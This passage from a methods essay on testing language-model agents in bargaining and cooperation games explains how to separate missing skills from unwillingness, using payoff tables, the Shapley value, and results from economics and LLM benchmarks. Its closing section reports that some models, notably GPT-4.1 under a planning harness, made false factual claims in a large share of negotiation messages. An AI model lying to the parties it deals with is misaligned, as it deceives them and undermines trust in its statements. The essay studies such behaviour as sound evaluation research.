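| Cooperating was the reasonable choice | Defecting earned more under the rules, and the prompt asked for points | A calculation of the agent's best reply to its partner |
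| The agent's stated reasons caused its choice | It would have made the same choice without them | A change to the fact or the reasoning that the agent cites |

Experimental economists faced the same problem with human players decades ago, and several of these controls come from their work.

### Other abilities the agent may lack

A bargainer may need to plan ahead, which a calculator can't do for it. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) had people bargain for up to three rounds over a shrinking sum of money. *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* (1993) describes a version in which the players take turns making offers. The sum starts at $5.00 and falls to $2.50 in the second round and $1.25 in the third.

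A selfish player can find the best opening offer by working backwards. In the third round, the first player makes the offer again and can keep nearly all of the $1.25, because the other player gets nothing by refusing. In the second round, the second player therefore has to offer $1.25 and keeps the other $1.25. So the first player can open by offering $1.25 and keep $3.75. These choices form an equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

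People offered $2.11 on average, which is much closer to an equal split. They might have been trying to be fair, or they might not have thought ahead. Johnson and colleagues separated these explanations by changing the opponent and then teaching the subjects to work backwards.

| Opponent and training | Average offer |
|---|---|
| Another person | $2.11 |
| A robot known to play the equilibrium | $1.84 |
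| The same kind of robot, after a lesson in working backwards | $1.22 |

Offers fell by 27 cents when the opponent was a robot and by another 62 cents after the lesson. As Johnson and colleagues point out, a theory based only on fairness predicts equilibrium offers to robots, but untrained subjects offered robots much more. Most of the apparent generosity was therefore a failure to plan. The sums were easy, so a calculator would probably have changed little, and an experimenter who had supplied one might have wrongly attributed all of the apparent generosity to fairness.

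Fairness may not explain all of the 27 cents either. A player might expect a person to refuse a low offer out of anger, or because that person hasn't worked out the equilibrium. When trained subjects bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11, so training one player was not enough to produce the equilibrium.

Hu and Frank (2024) made a related point about language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, which predates most of the experiments on bargaining agents. They borrowed the idea of task demands from developmental psychology. A task demand is a difficulty in a test that is unrelated to the ability under study. For example, a child may understand a story but fail to answer a question about it because the question is confusing.

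Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. In some tests, they compared answers the model wrote with the probabilities it gave to a fixed set of answers. In others, they compared asking the model a question about language, such as which of two sentences was more grammatical, with reading its preference directly from its probabilities. The models generally did better when tested through their probabilities, which demands less of them, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. This relationship with size was statistically significant for every kind of task except puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, one of the four kinds tested. One family of models, Pythia, mostly didn't show it.

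These were old models without any chatbot training, and none of them bargained. But if the pattern carries over, a failure that remains despite the help is weaker evidence of unwillingness in a small model than in a large one, because the small model is more likely to be struggling with some other part of the task. Help can also add a new difficulty, since an agent that can add 40 and 40 may still fail to write a calculator call in the required format.

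A version of the game with shared interests can reveal missing abilities without requiring the experimenter to list them all. The harness could keep the buyer's and seller's private points, the messages and the limit on rounds, but give each agent the sum of both agents' points. If the agents still fail to reach deals, a conflict of interest can't be the reason. Hanabi already has shared scoring.

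Success in the shared version shows less than failure does, because the agents no longer have to judge how hard to push or whether their partner is bluffing. They may succeed and still lack a skill that ordinary bargaining requires.

Shared interests also don't remove all doubt about the partner. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ways to bring about cooperation, included a stag hunt as a baseline. In this game, two hunters do best if both hunt a stag, but each can safely hunt a hare alone. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to find and play the better option. Caution could explain this, but greed can't, because neither player can earn more than by hunting the stag together. If a stag were worth 4 points to each hunter, a failed stag hunt 0 and a hare 3, an agent should hunt the stag only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that its partner will too.

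### Whether the agent used the help

Johnson and colleagues recorded how their subjects looked up information on a computer display. Subjects without instruction could look up the amounts for every round, but they did not do so in the right order, or for long enough, to plan by working backwards. A harness could collect a similar record from a language-model agent by putting each round's payoffs behind a separate tool call. This would add some bookkeeping, so the comparison group would need the same arrangement.

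Help that stays on the screen can also have little effect. In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) gave each player 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. A token paid 1 cent to a player who kept it, or half a cent to each of the four group members if the player put it into a common pot. Each contributed token therefore earned the group 2 cents but cost its contributor half a cent, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. The players had a table of returns from the pot and another of past play.

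In one condition, a person played with three computers. The subjects knew the computers' contributions were fixed in advance and saw their total before choosing. Contributing could not help another player or encourage anyone to contribute later. Even so, the subjects put 28.6 per cent of their tokens into the pot, compared with 52.8 per cent in groups of four people. Houser and Kurzban attribute the contributions in the computer groups to confusion. If people in the human groups were equally confused, confusion accounts for 28.6/52.8, or 54 per cent, of the contributions there.

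The payoff table evidently did not make the incentives clear to everyone. It covered only the return from the pot, so players still had to compare that with what they would earn by keeping a token. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that some subjects may have wanted to save the experimenter money, tried not to look greedy, or disbelieved the instructions. A language model told that its partner is a script might also treat that as false.

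The same idea applies to failures of cooperation. For example, Piatti and colleagues ran a test in which a model chose its catch with no group around it. If a model overfishes when it is alone, the overfishing isn't a failure to cooperate.

Comprehension questions help, but the result can depend heavily on the question. *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) responds to two experiments by Wang and colleagues in which subjects had to pass a quiz on the game's incentives before playing. Wang and colleagues then measured comprehension and reported that only 2.5 to 4 per cent of subjects misunderstood the game. But in the second experiment, 74 per cent of subjects wrongly answered a comprehension question from an earlier study, despite having passed the quiz.

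An experimenter should therefore ask an agent several questions, including at least one that requires it to use the help to make a comparison. A buyer that can read "middle/fast: 80" from a table may be unable to say how many points it would lose by walking away with 60. Even correct answers show only what the agent can do when asked. Llama-3-70B could find the sustainable catch in a test but didn't act on it in the fishery, and the negotiators that Zhang and colleagues tested gained little from the posterior.

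### Whether the help changed how the agent saw the game

In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni (1995) shows how much a small piece of information can change behaviour. His subjects played a similar game in groups of five, with 60 tokens each and new groups in every round. They contributed 44 per cent of their tokens on average. In a second condition, Andreoni told subjects after each round how their earnings ranked within their group. He paid them as before and avoided any suggestion of a contest in the instructions, but contributions fell to 23 per cent.

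The ranking may have helped subjects see that contributing cost them money, but it may also have distracted them from helping one another and made them want to finish first. Andreoni recognised both possibilities and did not attribute the difference to either. An experimenter who assumed that the ranking only corrected mistakes would have concluded that about half of the original contributions were errors.

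A rank depends on the other players' private earnings, so it fails the content test. But help that passes the test could have a similar effect. For example, a buyer that reads a long column of its own scores may start to put winning ahead of reaching a deal.

Extra text can apparently reduce understanding even when it is accurate and relevant. *Is intuition really cooperative?* measured how many people understood which choice in a public goods game was best for themselves and which was best for the group. With short instructions, 43.3 per cent got both right. With longer instructions, which included detailed explanations and numerical examples meant to help, the figure fell to 31.8 per cent. A separate version with a tool raised it to 51.4 per cent.

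Experimenters can use an irrelevant tool to test whether a change in behaviour comes from the help itself or from adding anything at all. In a new version of Cremonini's experiment, for example, the experimenter could let some suspects telephone a service that gives only the weather forecast. If their cooperation changed as much as that of suspects who telephoned a lawyer, the lawyer's advice would not explain the change. If the help is a table, the control could be a table of the same length that lists each product's colour and weight.

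Neither control tests whether a payoff table makes an agent focus on its own score. In a game with public payoffs, an experimenter could test this with two accurate tables. Take the earlier example of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against tit for tat:

| Agent's strategy | Agent's own total | Combined total |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 60 |
| Always defect | 14 | 23 |

One group would see only the agent's own totals, and the other only the combined totals. Cooperation gives the higher total in both columns, and both can be calculated from the rules and the partner's strategy. If the two groups answered questions about the game equally well but cooperated at different rates, the difference would probably come from what each table emphasised.

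### Whether cooperating was the better choice

A competent agent may still defect because defecting earns it more points. Tewolde and colleagues tested this in four social dilemmas that require very little arithmetic. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. The others were a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma with four possible prices.

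The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts left out the names of the games, gave the actions neutral labels and told each model to maximise its own points.

When the models played only once, all except GPT-4o consistently defected, most often 100 per cent of the time. This included the two non-reasoning models. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. A calculator would be very unlikely to change the other models' choices, because an agent that wants the most points is correct to choose 3 points over 2 and 1 over 0.

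Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation pay:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time, and can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players change partners each round and can see a new partner's record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** Each player may let a mediator choose its action. The mediator's plan is public and depends on who else has delegated.
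- **Contracts:** The players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, the models proposed the terms themselves and voted on them.

A contract can change the best choice with one rule. Suppose a player that defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2 points. The lone defector then gets 3 − 2 = 1 point and the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2. Each player therefore gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other does. Any other payment above 1 point would also make cooperation the better choice.

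Repetition encourages cooperation through the threat of retaliation. With an 80 per cent chance of another round, a game lasts five rounds on average. Two players that always cooperate can each expect 5 × 2 = 10 points. A player that defects from the start against a partner that never forgives gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 7.

The table shows how far each mechanism raised the average payoff from what players get if everybody defects (0%) towards what they get if everybody cooperates (100%). The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

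| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection for higher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | not measured |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | not measured |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Models that defected in the single games often cooperated when it was in their interest, so they were not generally unable or unwilling to cooperate. Selection for higher payoffs reduced cooperation when there was no mechanism and increased it under repetition, mediation and contracts. Unlike a calculator, these mechanisms do not count as help in the sense used here, because they change the payoffs or the available actions and so fail the rules test. Adding them tests how the models respond to new incentives rather than to easier arithmetic.

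The failures that remain under the mechanisms are harder to interpret. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation and contracts can support cooperation in equilibrium, and that repetition and the fuller version of reputation can too if further rounds are likely enough. The large differences in results between these mechanisms must therefore come partly from how well the models handle each one. Under mediation, GPT-4o earned only 24 per cent of the gain from cooperation, while both versions of Gemini earned more than 85 per cent. GPT-4o often failed to delegate even after a mediator had won the vote. But universal defection is also still an equilibrium under every mechanism, so an agent that expects its partners to defect or reject the contract is not necessarily making an error.

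An experimenter can compare each choice with the agent's best reply to its actual partner. If the partner is scripted, the experimenter can calculate the expected payoff of each action. If the partner is another model, the harness can restart the game from the same point many times, force each action in turn and compare the average payoffs.

| | Cooperating earns the agent more | Defecting earns the agent more |
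|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | Self-interest or goodwill | Goodwill or error |
| **Agent defects** | Error, distrust or spite | Self-interest or obedience to the prompt |

The models' defection in the single games belongs in the bottom right cell. It is weak evidence of what they would do without instructions to maximise their own points. An experimenter could study that by removing the instruction or replacing it with one to maximise the group's total. o3's withholding is better evidence of an uncooperative tendency, because it was told to maximise group revenue and would have lost nothing by sharing.

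### Whether the stated reasons caused the choice

An agent's written reasoning often seems to show whether it was confused or unwilling. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read the models' reasoning and mark which of 15 kinds of justification appeared in it. They left out the version of Gemini that answered without explanation. Models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs. In the single games, only a few responses, all from Gemini with reasoning, mentioned anything like trust or the group's welfare.

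This fits the models' instructions, but a model that defected out of habit could have written the same justifications afterwards.

An experimenter can test a model's stated reason by changing the fact it refers to. If a model says it defects because defecting earns more, the experimenter can swap the payoffs so that cooperating earns more, changing nothing else in the prompt. The model passes the test if it then cooperates. The results with contracts and mediation are a rough version of this test, because the models often cooperated when cooperating earned more and still gave self-interested reasons. But those mechanisms also added proposals and votes, which could have influenced the models in other ways. Cremonini's plain agents would probably have failed the test, since they made nearly the same choices under all three sets of payoffs.

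Help can also test whether an agent's stated reason for refusing a deal is the real one. Suppose the buyer refuses middle/fast, saying "50 points is below my minimum", and the harness then gives it a table showing that the deal is worth 80. If the buyer accepts, the wrong sum probably caused the refusal. If it still refuses, now saying that delivery is too fast even though fast delivery is worth more to it, the sum was probably not the main cause.

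Another option is to edit the agent's reasoning. The harness could stop the agent partway, change "the seller will come down" to "the seller will not come down", and let the agent continue. If the agent then makes a different offer, that shows its written reasoning can affect its choices. It doesn't prove that the original sentence caused the original choice, though, because the agent may follow any text that appears in its reasoning.

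Stated reasons are still useful when they conflict with an experimenter's classification. One of Andreoni's subjects chose the selfish option for the first half of the experiment and then began contributing everything, explaining that he wanted to "give others a chance". Andreoni's method would count him as confused based on his actions alone.

### When the help makes the failure disappear

If an agent starts to cooperate once it has a payoff table, the table may have corrected an error or changed the agent's goal, so the change in behavior doesn't prove that the earlier failure was an error. The line about sustainable fishing in GovSim could have had either effect, because it gave the agent a number and also asked it to imagine everybody acting alike.

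Correcting an error can also reduce cooperation. In the public goods game, the selfish choice is to contribute nothing, so a confused player can only err by contributing too much. Andreoni used a third condition to estimate how often this happened. He again told subjects their rank, but now paid them by it, from 95 cents for the highest earner in a group to 65 cents for the lowest. The total payment was fixed, so contributions could no longer benefit the group and only lowered the contributor's rank. Andreoni treated subjects who still contributed as confused.

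| Condition | Tokens contributed | Subjects contributing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 44% | 28% |
| Told their rank | 23% | 43% |
| Told their rank and paid by it | 13% | 75% |

Andreoni estimated from the share of subjects who contributed something that confusion accounted for 33 per cent of the cooperation in the ordinary game and kindness for 43 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent, which disappeared when subjects learned their rank, could have been due to either. Confusion accounted for 81 per cent of cooperation in the first round but only 14 per cent in the last, so a one-round experiment would have made it look much more important than it was over the whole game.

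Houser and Kurzban's estimate of 54 per cent is within Andreoni's range for confusion (33 to 57 per cent). The agreement is reassuring because the two designs are probably biased in opposite directions. Andreoni's payment by rank makes the game more complicated and may add confusion, while Houser and Kurzban's use of computer players may make the incentives clearer and reduce it. Andreoni suggests that contributions fell over time because kind players gave up when others didn't reciprocate, whereas Houser and Kurzban find that a fall in confusion can explain the whole decline.

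Later work has not settled how much of people's cooperation comes from confusion. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* varied whether players could see their own payoffs and whether they could see what others contributed. Contributions fell most when players could see their payoffs. Most players showed signs of confusion when they played with computers. The study concludes that apparent altruism in these games comes mostly from self-interested people who are still learning how to play.

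A language model can also cooperate by mistake. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o sometimes identified the action that was best whatever its partner did, but chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Unpredictability has no value in a single prisoner's dilemma. Some of GPT-4o's cooperation was therefore probably a mistake rather than goodwill, and better help might have made it defect more consistently.

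An experimenter can distinguish a corrected error from persuasion by checking which choices change. Suppose that without the table, the buyer mistakenly values middle/fast at 50 points and correctly values middle/slow at 50, which is below its minimum of 60. If the table only corrects its arithmetic, the buyer should start accepting middle/fast and keep refusing middle/slow. If the table makes the buyer more eager to agree, it would be more likely to accept both. The deal rate could rise by the same amount in each case, so the experimenter needs to record which offers the buyer accepts and what it believed they were worth before it saw the table.

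## How to read a partial improvement

Help with calculation or bookkeeping seldom removes every failure. If a calculator raises a buyer's deal rate from 40 to 60 per cent, arithmetic may have been most of the problem or only a small part of it.

### The share of the gap closed

One way to judge an improvement is to compare it with the largest improvement possible. If B is the baseline (the result without help), H the result with help and C the ceiling, the share of the gap closed is

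(H − B)/(C − B).

Suppose a calculator raises the share of negotiations that end in an acceptable deal from 40 to 60 per cent. If the ceiling is 100 per cent, the calculator closes (60 − 40)/(100 − 40), or a third of the gap. If no acceptable deal exists in a fifth of the negotiations, the ceiling is 80 per cent and the calculator closes half the gap.

The choice of ceiling can matter even more in a real experiment. In Yadav and colleagues' game, automatic replies raised o3's output from about 34 tasks to 194. This increase closed 94 per cent of the gap to the scripted policy's 204 tasks, but only 46 per cent of the gap to the 380 that were possible if agents sent pieces without being asked.

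The harness was already answering every request, so neither remainder measures o3's unwillingness. Most of the larger remainder comes from a strategy that the prompt didn't suggest. More generally, a remainder includes the effects of every cause that the help didn't remove. Similarly, the control term in Zhang and colleagues' three-part bargaining gap included misunderstandings as well as any preference for walking away.

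When a script sets the ceiling, the ceiling also depends on the script's details. For their six-party game, Abdelnabi and colleagues wrote a script in which each party in turn improves the current deal for itself until the deal meets its minimum. They reported acceptable final deals in 37 per cent of games. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, couldn't reproduce this figure. They wrote a similar script that took the issues in random order instead of by priority, and it succeeded in 63 per cent of games. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 55 per cent, better than the first script but worse than the second.

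### Two kinds of help, in either order

Suppose an experimenter tests a calculator and a state summary in all four combinations and gets these deal rates:

| | No calculator | Calculator |
|---|---|---|
| **No state summary** | 40% | 50% |
| **State summary** | 50% | 80% |

Adding the calculator raises the deal rate by 10 points if the agents don't yet have the summary, and by 30 points if they do. Both figures are correct, but they measure the calculator's effect under different conditions.

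The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages the gain from adding each aid over the possible orders of adding them. The calculator's share is (10 + 30)/2 = 20 points, and the summary's share is the same. Together they account for the whole rise of 40 points.

The following breakdown of 100 negotiations would produce these rates:

| What stands in the way of a deal | Negotiations |
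|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 |
| Arithmetic only | 10 |
| Bookkeeping only | 10 |
| Both arithmetic and bookkeeping | 20 |
| Something else | 20 |

In the 20 negotiations with both problems, neither kind of help saves the deal alone, because a buyer that gets its sums right still repeats an offer the seller has refused, and a buyer that remembers the refusal still misjudges the next offer. Arithmetic was a problem in 30 negotiations and the only problem in 10. The Shapley value of 20 for help with arithmetic is a fair way to divide the credit, but it isn't the number of negotiations that arithmetic spoiled.

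To see how the calculator and the summary combine, an experimenter has to test all four versions, with neither, each alone, and both. Together they gave an improvement of 40 points, but the calculator alone gave only a quarter of that. Adding the separate effects of the calculator and the summary gives 20 points, half the true figure. Starting with both and removing one at a time overestimates the total, because each removal reduces the improvement by 30 points and the two losses add up to 60.

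### Sixteen versions of one prompt

Each added component doubles the number of versions, so researchers often test only a few. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested their prompt with some combinations of reasoning steps removed, but not all. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four steps: calculating the agent's own score for earlier deals, inferring the other parties' preferences, listing candidate deals and planning ahead. They ran 20 games with each version on two models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B.

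The table shows the effect of adding the step of inferring preferences to prompts that already contained different steps. The figures are the percentages of games that ended in an acceptable deal.

| Steps already in the prompt | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 → 25 | 95 → 80 |
| Planning | 55 → 55 | 90 → 90 |
| Own scores and candidates | 35 → 55 | 85 → 95 |
| Own scores, candidates and planning | 5 → 60 | 90 → 90 |

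For GPT-4o mini, the same step led to a 40-point drop when added first and a 55-point gain when added last. Its average effect over all 24 possible orders (its Shapley value) is about +9 points for GPT-4o mini and −4 for Qwen. With 20 games per version, each average has a standard error of 4 to 6 points, so neither effect is clearly different from zero.

The score of 5 per cent also looks suspicious. With that prompt, the party proposing the project offered an acceptable deal at some point in only 10 per cent of games, compared with at least 75 per cent with every other prompt. Something about this combination may have disrupted GPT-4o mini's play, so the score may be weak evidence about the value of inferring preferences. The problem didn't affect Qwen, so a researcher who had tested only Qwen would have missed it.

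In the original study, GPT-4 did best, at 81 per cent, with a prompt that kept the steps of inferring preferences and planning. With the same two steps, GPT-4o mini reached 55 per cent and Qwen 90. Both did slightly better with none of the four steps, at 65 and 95 per cent (Qwen also reached 95 with all the steps except planning), but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues warn that a single choice of prompt could reverse a comparison between models. Here Qwen led GPT-4o mini with every prompt, but its lead ranged from 20 to 85 points.

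An earlier replication, *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025), got a different result for the same model. It ran ten games with each of six prompts. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 30 per cent of games without any reasoning steps and 80 per cent with the combination that had been best for GPT-4. The difference between that 30 per cent and the later figure of 65 per cent without any steps may be due to chance, since they represent only 3 games out of 10 and 13 out of 20. The prompts may also have differed, because the original versions weren't available and each team had to reconstruct them. García and colleagues treated choosing among candidates as a separate step.

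The results of García and colleagues show that arithmetic errors can become more frequent without more deals failing. When they removed the calculation of earlier scores from an otherwise identical prompt, the share of proposals below the proposer's own minimum rose from 1.9 to 11.2 per cent, but successful games also rose, from seven to eight out of ten. An agent that miscalculates in the other parties' favour may make a deal easier to reach, so correcting its sums could lower the deal rate.

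### Faults that can look like a change in cooperation

Both replications also found a fault in the original code. Each agent is prompted to put its private reasoning and its public answer between different tags. If an agent left out the tags around its answer, the harness sent its whole reply, including its private plans, to everyone. García and colleagues found this formatting failure in 39 to 67 per cent of replies from four models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and in almost none from larger models.

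This makes it harder to test whether help works for a small model. Suppose a new prompt teaches the model to use the tags correctly. The other parties then stop seeing its private plans, which may have helped them find a deal or distracted them. A 5-point rise could therefore be a larger gain from clearer messages minus a loss from hiding the plans.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues repaired the fault by accepting answers with minor formatting errors. If they could not extract an answer, they stopped the game, recorded it as a failure and left it out of their other measures. A prompt that reduces these failures can lower the measured success rate, because the average then includes harder games that were previously left out. An experimenter should therefore also report the number of excluded games.

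They also found two errors in the scoring. The code lowered the minimum of the party proposing the project by 10 points in every game, although according to its prompt that party earned 10 extra points only for a unanimous deal. And when that party's final proposal was invalid, the code scored its last valid one instead. Both errors could make the agents look more successful than they were. The second would also hide the benefit of any help with writing the final proposal, because the code already replaced invalid proposals with valid ones.

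A failure in this game also doesn't show that the parties refused to cooperate. García and colleagues point out that the other parties don't decide how to vote on the final deal. The harness automatically counts a party as accepting if the deal meets that party's minimum. A final deal therefore fails because the agent proposing it misjudged or disregarded the others' needs, and the other five can't hold out against a deal that meets their minimums. When GPT-4o mini proposed a deal in a single reply, without any messages from the others, it succeeded in nine games out of ten, compared with eight with the full discussion. It could guess much of what the others wanted from the public description, which says, for example, that an environmental group fears harm to dolphins and sea lions.

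### A harness that helps some models more than others

Help can matter a great deal to one model and hardly at all to another. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PieArena* with negotiation exercises adapted from business school courses. Their harness draws on shared intentionality, the idea from psychology that people collaborate by forming joint goals and taking one another's perspective. Before each message, the agent privately summarises the offers so far and what the other side seems to want, then writes a private plan for its next turn.

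In one exercise, two copies of a model negotiated the terms for hiring a consultant, including the start date, city and salary. They had up to six rounds, and each of the 13 models played 20 times with and without the harness. The score was the joint gain (how much better off the two sides were in total than if they had walked away) as a share of the maximum possible. Pairs of business students averaged 0.87.

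The table shows some of the models without and with the harness. The last column counts each failed negotiation as zero.

| Model | Joint gain in completed deals | Deals out of 20 | Joint gain in all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 19 → 19 | 0.91 → 0.92 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.95 → 0.95 | 20 → 18 | 0.95 → 0.85 |
| Grok-3 | 0.85 → 0.96 | 19 → 15 | 0.81 → 0.72 |
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 0.84 → 0.93 | 18 → 18 | 0.76 → 0.84 |
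| GPT-4.1 | 0.81 → 0.90 | 18 → 16 | 0.72 → 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19 → 20 | 0.76 → 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.75 → 0.86 | 20 → 12 | 0.75 → 0.52 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the harness helps middle and lower-tier models a lot and frontier models only a little. This is broadly right for completed deals. Six models improved by more than chance would explain, while the three that started highest (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4) barely changed. But Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of its time, was among the six that improved, so a model's starting score on this task matters more than its general reputation.

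The strongest models also had so little room to improve that the share of the gap closed is nearly useless for them. GPT-5 gained 0.010 out of a possible 0.040, a quarter of the gap. But the 95% confidence interval for its gain runs from −0.020 to 0.040, so the harness could have closed the whole gap or widened it by half.

Counting failed negotiations changes the result. Averaged over all 13 models, the joint gain in completed deals rose from 0.86 to 0.92, but the number of deals fell from 240 to 222 out of 260. With failures counted as zero, the average fell from 0.79 to 0.78. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the harness closed 43 per cent of the gap in completed deals but almost doubled the gap when failed negotiations were included.

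A deal can be lost here without either side refusing it. Both sides must write down identical final terms that respect limits such as the cap on the signing bonus, so an agent that records one term wrongly also loses the deal. Model selection may also have contributed to the fall. To enter the initial pool, a model had to complete this exercise six times out of six without the harness, which favoured models that already did well unaided.

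### More planning and worse arithmetic

In two exercises where different models bargained with one another over several issues, Zhu and colleagues also checked whether each agent correctly reported what its final deal was worth to it.

| Model | Correct totals without the harness | Correct totals with the harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Grok-4 | 94% | 96% |
| Grok-3-mini | 81% | 63% |
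| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 57% |
| Grok-3 | 15% | 15% |

The researchers suggest that weaker models struggled because the summaries and plans gave them more to read while doing the calculation. If so, a calculator would help Claude Sonnet 4.5 more with the harness than without it, and the improvement from each aid would again depend on which was added first.

Agents that were bad at arithmetic could still get good deals, though. With the harness, Grok-3-mini's average share of the joint gain rose from 45 to 53 per cent, even as its totals became less accurate. Its opponents all had the harness too, so it improved relative to them. Grok-3 usually reported its total wrongly and still took 57 per cent. An agent can know that a higher salary is better for it without being able to add up the whole package.

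Across 3,270 completed deals that left both sides better off than walking away, Zhu and colleagues found no detectable relationship between being more accurate than the opponent and taking a larger share. This is evidence against the idea that arithmetic errors substantially reduced what agents got from the deals they made. The analysis excludes negotiations that ended without a deal, so it can't show how many deals such errors prevented.

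### Rescued deals and lost deals

Gemini 2.5 Flash's lost deals are easy to see because the total fell so far. Losses can also hide behind a rise. Suppose an experimenter runs 100 negotiations with the same seeds, without help and then with a payoff table:

| | Deal with the table | No deal with the table |
|---|---|---|
| **Deal without the table** | 40 | 10 |
| **No deal without the table** | 20 | 30 |

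With the table, the deal rate rises from 50 to 60 per cent, because 20 negotiations that had failed now end in a deal and 10 that had succeeded now fail. If the experimenter reported only the gain, readers might assume that 10 negotiations had improved and the rest had stayed the same. The 10 new failures are also the negotiations most worth reading, because they may show that the table confused the buyer or made it hold out for more.

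Counts of changed outcomes also show how strong the evidence is. If the table made no difference, each changed outcome would be equally likely to be a deal gained or a deal lost, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would happen about 10 per cent of the time. If the table had rescued 10 deals and lost none, the net gain would be the same, but a split that uneven would happen by chance only 0.2 per cent of the time.

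Even with matched seeds, some deals will appear or vanish by chance. The experimenter can measure this by running the version without help twice. If those two runs also differ in about 30 negotiations, the deals lost with the table may be ordinary variation. Running each seed ten times in each version is better still. If a negotiation ends in a deal in nine of ten runs without the table but only two of ten with it, the table very probably harmed it.

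As with deal rates, the experimenter should count negotiations where an acceptable deal was possible separately from those where none was. Suppose 8 of the 20 new deals came from negotiations in which the buyer should have walked away. The table then led to 12 good deals and 8 mistakes. Likewise, losing a deal is an improvement if the buyer had been wrong to sign it.

In a study by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4.1's deal rate in the exercises with several issues stayed at 96.5 per cent with the harness, but the share of those deals that were at least as good as walking away fell from 96.8 to 89.6 per cent. Deal rates alone would not show this decline. Many of the models that the researchers screened also signed bad deals. Of 232 models, 83 reached at least one agreement in six attempts at an exercise where the two sides' requirements were incompatible.

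### Four explanations for a partial gain

A rise from 40 to 50 per cent when agents are given a calculator can have several explanations, and each predicts a different result in a further test.

| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Several problems occur in the same negotiation | The calculator and the summary together rescue deals that neither rescues alone |
| Different negotiations fail for different reasons | The calculator and the summary rescue different deals, and giving both rescues few others |
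| The agent doesn't always use the help | Most remaining failures are in runs where it didn't open the calculator, and a table of totals rescues them |
| The help also nudges the agent | A similar table without the totals raises the deal rate as much, or the agent signs more bad deals |

In the earlier example, the calculator and the summary each raised the deal rate from 40 to 50 per cent on its own. If using both had rescued only negotiations with a single problem, the rate could have risen to at most 60 per cent. It rose to 80 per cent, which fits the idea that many negotiations had both problems.

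Uptake could also produce the same numbers. The summary might remind the buyer that an offer is waiting for an answer, which prompts it to open the calculator. Logs would help separate the two explanations. If the buyer opened the calculator equally often with and without the summary, and used the answers, it more likely had two separate problems. If the summary doubled the number of calculator calls, the buyer may previously have failed to notice when it needed a calculation.

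Nudging is the hardest of the four to rule out when help includes advice. The harness that Zhu and colleagues built, like the Sherlock prompt in Hanabi, combines a record of the game with advice on strategy. The advice is to make ambitious early offers, trade low-priority issues for high-priority ones, and accept an offer that meets the agent's criteria. So better deals could come from the record or from the advice.

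The harness also changed how honestly some models bargained. A separate model judged what share of each agent's messages contained false factual claims. With the harness, the share fell from 27 to 19 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and rose from 33 to 46 per cent for GPT-4.1. A better record of the offers doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to lie more or less, so the planning advice is a plausible cause. Giving agents the record without the planning advice would test this. If GPT-4.1 then lied about as often as it did without the harness but still reached better deals, the record would explain the better deals and the planning advice would probably explain the extra lies.
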